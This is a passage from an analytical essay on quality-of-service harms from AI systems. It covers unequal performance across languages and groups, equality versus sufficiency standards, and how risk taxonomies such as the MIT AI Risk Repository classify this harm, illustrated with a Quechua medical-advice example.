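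The gap in Claude's answers is a loss of service by any of the definitions above, but the routing is harder to classify. Users who were sent to weaker models got answers that were about as good, did no extra work and had no way of knowing about the routing. Under Microsoft's definition, which is based on a system's effects on people, the routing would not be unfair either.

Still, patients with a foreign accent could reasonably object if a clinic always sent them to its least experienced doctors, even if they recovered as well as everyone else. The clinic would be exposing them to a risk for no good reason, since the next patient may be the one for whom experience matters. That objection also applies to the router, whereas a complaint about being looked down on has little force against a program that counts words. Koul's questions were short and similar in length, and the router moved so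 few of them that the test could have missed a modest loss. A loss might appear with longer and more varied queries.

This evidence shows that the routing could cause a quality-of-service harm, but not that it has caused one. A risk taxonomy can list it as a risk. A developer who knows about it should test harder queries or stop routing by length.

### Equal service or good enough service

Even when a loss has been measured, whether it counts as a harm depends on the standard of comparison. One standard is equality, under which a group has a complaint if the system works better for others. The other is sufficiency, under which a group has a complaint only if the system does not work well enough for its members. The two can lead to opposite conclusions. A speech recognizer with word error rates of 2% for one group and 5% for another fails a strict test of equality, while one with a 30% error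 rate for every group passes. If "good enough" means an error rate below 10%, the first recognizer is sufficient for both groups and the second is sufficient for none.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) defends a version of sufficiency that sets the same absolute minimum level of performance for every group, so whether a group meets it does not depend on how well the model serves anyone else. One attraction of this rule is that improving a model can never make it less fair.

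Equality lacks this property, which leads to the *leveling-down objection*. A developer can close a gap by making the system worse for the people it serves best. Nobody gains, yet the system has become fairer by the standard of equality. Few companies would do this on purpose, but a rule could have the same effect by accident. Suppose a new model would raise accuracy from 90% to 96% in English and from 60% to 63% in Quechua. The gap would grow from 30 points to 33. A rule that capped the gap at 30 points would block the release and leave both groups with the older, worse model.

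The objection does not apply to every loss for the better-served group. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), a study of what users consider fair, includes an option that sets both groups' accuracy at the average of the two. Under that option, one group loses accuracy and the other gains it, so the question is whether the gain justifies the loss.

Defenders of equality have two replies. The philosophical one denies the principle behind the objection, which is roughly that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin, 2003) challenges this principle. If Temkin is right, equally bad service could be better in one respect than unequal service, but still worse overall, since equality need not be the only thing that matters. This position is coherent, but it gives a developer no reason to make the English version worse.

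A practical reply is to combine equality with a baseline for each group, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests, so that a fairness rule cannot leave any group worse off than it would have been without the rule. This removes the objection but sometimes makes equality impossible, for example when nobody knows how to improve the Quechua service.

Setting a minimum level does not automatically prevent leveling down. For example, a rule might require that an equal share of each group get usable transcripts. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that enforcing equal shares above a threshold could lower the share in every group. The alternative it describes, "leveling up," requires some measure to reach a set level, without comparing groups. Someone must still choose the measure and the level.

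Sufficiency also has a weakness, because what counts as "enough" can depend on what other people have. A speech recognizer that gets one word in ten wrong is a nuisance while most callers still speak to a clerk. If the technology comes to work so well for the majority that companies close their staffed phone lines, the same error rate may no longer be good enough, because it shuts the remaining callers out. The size of the gap can reveal this problem before the minimum is revised, which is a reason to track both, as Microsoft's 2022 Standard does.

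### When is a model "fair enough"?

In DeepMind's 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues asked, "when is a model 'fair enough'?" They argued that measuring language models is not enough without thresholds for judging the results. They gave no figures for these thresholds and explained why they are hard to set.

People disagree about what performance is acceptable, so the report calls for a broad range of people to help decide. It also raises the question of which reference group is right for a given product. For an automated tax helpline, it might be the average caller or elderly callers who cannot use the website instead. A threshold may also need regular revision, since a fixed one can preserve outdated expectations. The report adds that riskier uses call for stricter thresholds and that a language model may be unable to meet the strictest. An organization that took its threshold seriously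 would then not use the model, even for the group it serves best.

There may also be too little data on a small group to show whether a model meets the threshold for it. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* warns that if testers presume the model does until the data prove otherwise, they may certify a level of service far above what the group's members actually get. If testers instead presume that the model falls short, they cannot certify it for that group until they have collected more data, which gives the developer a reason to pay for the collection.

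## How this harm relates to other risk categories

The category a taxonomy assigns to unequal performance need not reflect its causes or effects. For example, a framework may list a performance gap under discrimination even though, in a particular case, the worst result is that someone takes the wrong medicine.

### Where the frameworks put it

Microsoft's 2020 white paper and Shelby and colleagues both treat quality of service as a type of harm separate from allocation harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still uses this division, with separate sections on quality-of-service, representational and allocational harms in its chapter on data.

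The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks, follows DeepMind instead. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 1.3, "Unequal performance across groups," is in the domain "Discrimination & toxicity," along with unfair discrimination and exposure to toxic content.

The repository draws on 74 frameworks, but it offers limited evidence that unequal performance belongs under discrimination, because it largely inherited that placement from DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy. The team started with that taxonomy, partly because researchers cite it so often, and revised it wherever the collected risks did not fit. Most of the risks that did not fit concerned system safety, security and governance, and the team added new categories for them. It left the entry on lower performance in the area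 where DeepMind had put it.

DeepMind's "Lower performance for some languages and social groups" became "Unequal performance across groups" in a revision that broadened several labels to cover more than language models. The repository's short definition refers to "group membership" and does not mention languages, though a longer description gives them as an example. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. A team that used only the short definitions could compare results by race and gender without testing a second language.

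The short definition also lists reduced benefits, increased effort and alienation, which match the three sub-types in Shelby and colleagues' review. The repository therefore combines DeepMind's placement of this harm with the review's later account of how poor service affects people.

Only about 1% of the collected risks are in this subdomain. They come from twelve documents, or 16% of the total, while 63% of the documents include a risk classed as unfair discrimination. Three of the twelve are DeepMind taxonomies, and another is *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, by Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023).

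These figures probably understate how many frameworks mention the problem, because the coders assigned each risk to the single most relevant subdomain. The *Generative AI Profile* (2024) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a likely example. It puts "performance disparities" between groups or languages under a broader category, "Harmful Bias or Homogenization." The repository lists risks from NIST under unfair discrimination and toxic content but none under unequal performance.

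The team also excluded non-English documents because it lacked the resources to find and translate them. This exclusion could matter more for this harm than for most risks, since people whom AI serves badly in their own language may well have written about it in that language.

| Framework | Name | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2020) | Quality of service | One of five types of harm |
| DeepMind (2021 and 2022) | Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Under discrimination |
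| Shelby and colleagues | Quality-of-service harms | One of five types of harm |
| NIST (2024) | Performance disparities | Under harmful bias or homogenization |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unequal performance across groups | Under discrimination and toxicity |

Some work on generative AI, as noted earlier, places it under representational harm instead.

### Who or what causes it

The repository also sorts risks by cause. For unequal performance, the coders attributed 59% of cases to the AI system and 24% to people, with the rest mixed or unclear. They classed 88% as unintentional. Yet the subdomain's definition gives the cause as "decisions in AI system design and biased training data," and choosing poor training data counts as a human action under the coding guide.

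The coders followed the wording of each source document, so these percentages describe how people write about unequal performance rather than what causes it. A company that searched the database for risks with human causes, hoping to find decisions it could change, would miss most of the entries on unequal performance. The coders also classified only 18% of these entries as risks that occur before deployment, although a developer can measure a performance gap between languages before release.

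### When someone else uses the system

Poor service can turn into an allocation harm when an organization uses the system to judge people. Shelby and colleagues give the example of job application videos. Suppose an employer transcribes applicants' answers and has a program score the text. At the error rates that Ginjala and colleagues measured for Qwen3-ASR, the transcript of a 200-word answer would contain about 17 errors for a Black applicant and about 6 for a white applicant. If the scoring program marks down muddled sentences, the Black applicant would get a lower score for the same answer. How often this would lead to a rejection depends on the scoring program and the cutoff, so it cannot be determined from error rates alone.

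Shelby and colleagues also mention errors in court transcripts, which they class as a political and civic harm. Similarly, Ziems and colleagues point out that a model that helps doctors take clinical notes affects patients who never use it.

In all these cases the customer is the employer, court or hospital, and the person whose words the system gets wrong may never see the transcript. Without seeing it, she cannot rephrase her words or correct the errors, as she could with her own dictation program, and she does not know there is anything to complain about. A developer who relies on customer feedback to find performance gaps is therefore likely to miss the ones with the most serious consequences.

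### Erasure

Quality-of-service harm is linked to representational harm mainly through *erasure*. Shelby and colleagues use this term when people, attributes or objects associated with a group are systematically missing or underrepresented in a system. In one of their examples, a woman planning to marry her female partner searched for lesbian weddings and kept getting pictures of straight ones. The search engine served her badly because it did not give her what she asked for. Its results also erased lesbian couples, and would have done so if a straight user had typed the same words.

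A dictation error usually lacks this second element because the garbled sentence does not depict anyone. Such errors can still contribute indirectly to erasure. If a model works badly in Quechua, people who also know Spanish will tend to use Spanish with it. They then write less in Quechua, which leaves less text for training the next model. This feedback loop is plausible, but its effect would depend on how much of a language's written text comes from people using such tools, and for Quechua that share may be small.

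Erasure and poor service also need different tests. An auditor can check image search for erasure by looking at which couples appear in the results, but to check for poor service she must compare how often lesbian users and other users find what they are looking for. A search engine could pass the first test by adding a few lesbian couples to the results of every wedding search and still fail the second.

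### Wrong answers and missing answers

Quality-of-service harm partly overlaps with misinformation, because worse answers are often false. An answer can also be useless without being false, as in DeepMind's Czech example, where the model replied "I do not know."

A developer can reduce misinformation without reducing quality-of-service harm. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in Quechua and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The developer then makes it decline to answer when its confidence is low. It now gives 45 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 45 refusals. False answers have fallen by three quarters, but Quechua speakers also get fewer correct answers. That is probably a good trade-off for medical questions, but it may not be for help with a school essay. An assessor would have to measure both harms to see the trade-off.

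Good performance in one language may also make errors in another more dangerous. DeepMind's 2021 report argues that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more. Similarly, someone who has found a model reliable in Spanish for a year has little reason to doubt it when she switches to Quechua.

### Access and economic inequality

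The sixth area of DeepMind's taxonomy, environmental and economic harms, includes "disparate access to benefits due to hardware, software, skill constraints." Poor access means that people cannot reach or operate a system, for example because they lack a fast connection, whereas poor service means that they can use it but it works badly for them. DeepMind's 2021 report does not fully separate the two, since it lists language among the barriers to access, and they can be hard to separate in practice. For example, if a model's Quechua is so bad that nobody uses it, Quechua speakers effectively lack access to the model in their language.

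The report also describes how unequal performance leads to economic inequality. Companies find it easier to build products for people whom the underlying model serves well. If a model handles Quechua poorly, a firm that wants to sell a tutoring app or a crop adviser to Quechua speakers starts with a worse component and may decide not to build the product. The people who lose out are often already poor, so the income gap grows and they become less attractive customers for the next product.

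This argument rests on incentives rather than a measured effect, and DeepMind's labels reflect some uncertainty, since the 2021 report marks disparate access as an observed risk and the 2022 version marks it as anticipated. The opposite effect is also possible. The report notes that language technology could help people who cannot read or who have learning disabilities, and a mediocre model may help someone with no other source of advice more than an excellent one helps someone with a lawyer and a family doctor.

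The AI Risk Repository makes the link between unequal performance and unequal access harder to find. Slattery and colleagues placed DeepMind's entry on disparate access under "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits," which they describe as a few groups concentrating power and resources. That description does not easily cover a farmer whose phone cannot run an app.

### How toxicity filters can widen the gap

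Poor performance can cause other harms, but it can also be a side effect of trying to prevent them. Developers use automatic filters to detect toxic language, such as slurs and threats. DeepMind's 2021 report cites several studies in which these filters wrongly flagged harmless text from marginalized groups more often than other text, with an especially clear bias against African American English. One difficulty is that the same word can be an insult when an outsider uses it but ordinary speech within a group.

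A biased filter can lower performance in two ways. If it screens what users write, it blocks harmless messages, and the people who wrote them get no answer. If it screens training data, the model trains on less text in the affected dialect and may learn it less well. Suppose African American English makes up 2% of a collection of harmless text, and a filter wrongly removes 20% of it but only 5% of everything else. The dialect's share falls only slightly, to 1.7%, so a summary of the data might not reveal the problem. But the filter has removed a fifth of the dialect's text, and probably a larger share of its informal conversation, which is the kind of language people use with a chatbot.

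The report cites evidence that methods for making a language model less toxic can bias it against marginalized groups. A cruder method is to make a model avoid sensitive subjects altogether. The report's example is a model that will complete a sentence about the Cultural Revolution but not one about the Holocaust, which leaves a gap in what people can learn from it.

All of this evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, and newer filters may judge context better. But the conflict remains for any filter that makes more mistakes on one dialect, because making the filter stricter will usually remove more harmless text in that dialect.

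A remedy for toxic language, such as a stricter filter, can worsen unequal performance, so the same people should look at both. This is a better reason for DeepMind's grouping of the two harms than a shared cause. A team that measured only toxicity would record the stricter filter as an improvement even if it made performance more unequal.

Safety behavior, such as declining a dangerous request, can also be weaker in some languages than in others.

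### A wrong answer about medicine

Suppose a woman in the Peruvian Andes takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks a chatbot in Quechua whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. In English or Spanish, she would get a warning that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and advice to talk to a doctor first. The answer she gets in Quechua is that the two are safe together, so she takes both.

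An assessor could describe this failure in at least six ways, and each description suggests a different test.

| Label | What the assessor tests | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Whether medical answers are true | Errors in Quechua, if most test questions are in English |
| Unequal performance | Error rates on the same questions in several languages | How dangerous each error is |
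| Unfair discrimination | Whether answers change with the patient's stated ethnicity | Errors that depend on the language of the question |
| Representational harm | How the model portrays Quechua speakers | An answer that does not mention them |
| Allocation harm | Who gets appointments or treatment | Advice given outside any formal decision |
| Unequal access | Whether Quechua speakers can get online and use the app | What happens once they do |

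A false medical answer that could be fatal seems to count as misinformation, but a misinformation test that measures only overall accuracy can miss poor performance in one language. Suppose a test has 1,000 medical questions, 950 in English and 50 in Quechua, and a model answers 98% of the English questions and 70% of the Quechua questions correctly. Its overall accuracy is 96.6%, so it would meet a 95% pass mark despite getting 30% of the Quechua questions wrong.

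Comparing a model's accuracy across languages would reveal a gap in performance, but it would not show how serious the errors are. Two models that each answer 70% of medical questions in Quechua correctly would get the same score, even if one made all its mistakes on low-risk questions about vitamins and the other made some on questions about bleeding.

The discrimination test could give false reassurance. An assessor might write in English, "I am a Quechua woman and I take warfarin," and get the same correct warning as any other patient. The test would not detect a failure that occurs only when a patient writes in Quechua.

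Better access would increase the harm here. If a charity gave out phones and data plans across the region, more people would receive the wrong answer, and the charity would count each of them as a success.

The most useful test combines the first two rows of the table by asking the same medical questions in each language and reporting the dangerous errors separately. Neither label would necessarily lead an assessor to run this test. Classification is also difficult because the repository allows only one subdomain per risk, and the choice between misinformation and unequal performance would depend largely on how the source document described the case.

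### For and against a separate category

A separate category gives the problem a name, a test and someone responsible for it. This matters most where no other category applies, as with the laptop owner whose camera does not recognize her. A separate category also lets developers act early, by comparing performance across languages before release instead of waiting for evidence that someone took the wrong medicine. Without one, the problem may be overlooked. NIST's framework mentions performance disparities, but they are not visible in a database that files the broader category containing them under discrimination.

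One objection to a separate quality-of-service category is that it may end up with only the mild cases. An assessor is likely to file a wrong answer under misinformation if it injures someone, and a transcription error becomes an allocation harm if someone loses a job because of it. The remaining cases mostly involve annoyance and extra effort. A manager who sees only those cases will reasonably give the category a low priority, even though the same performance gap caused the injury and the lost job.

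A deeper objection is that unequal performance can occur within every other category in these lists, which makes it a different kind of entry. Misinformation, privacy leaks and toxic output can each affect some groups more often than others. For example, a privacy filter trained mostly on American data might remove American addresses and miss Indonesian ones. On this view, a taxonomy should require results broken down by group and language for every category.

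Testing the other subdomains across languages is right in principle but would take a lot of work. The repository has 23 of them, so testing each in ten languages would require 230 sets of tests, not counting dialects. Some subdomains, such as environmental harm, would not need multilingual tests, but many would. When a requirement applies to every team, it can also happen that no team takes responsibility for it.

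The two approaches are compatible if a taxonomy lets one failure carry several labels. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they reviewed, and they advise against treating the types in isolation. The warfarin answer could count as both misinformation and unequal performance. An organization would have to count incidents separately from labels, or one wrong answer would be counted as two incidents. Using several labels would let the team responsible for unequal performance see the serious cases as well as the annoying ones, and decide which of the 230 tests to run first.
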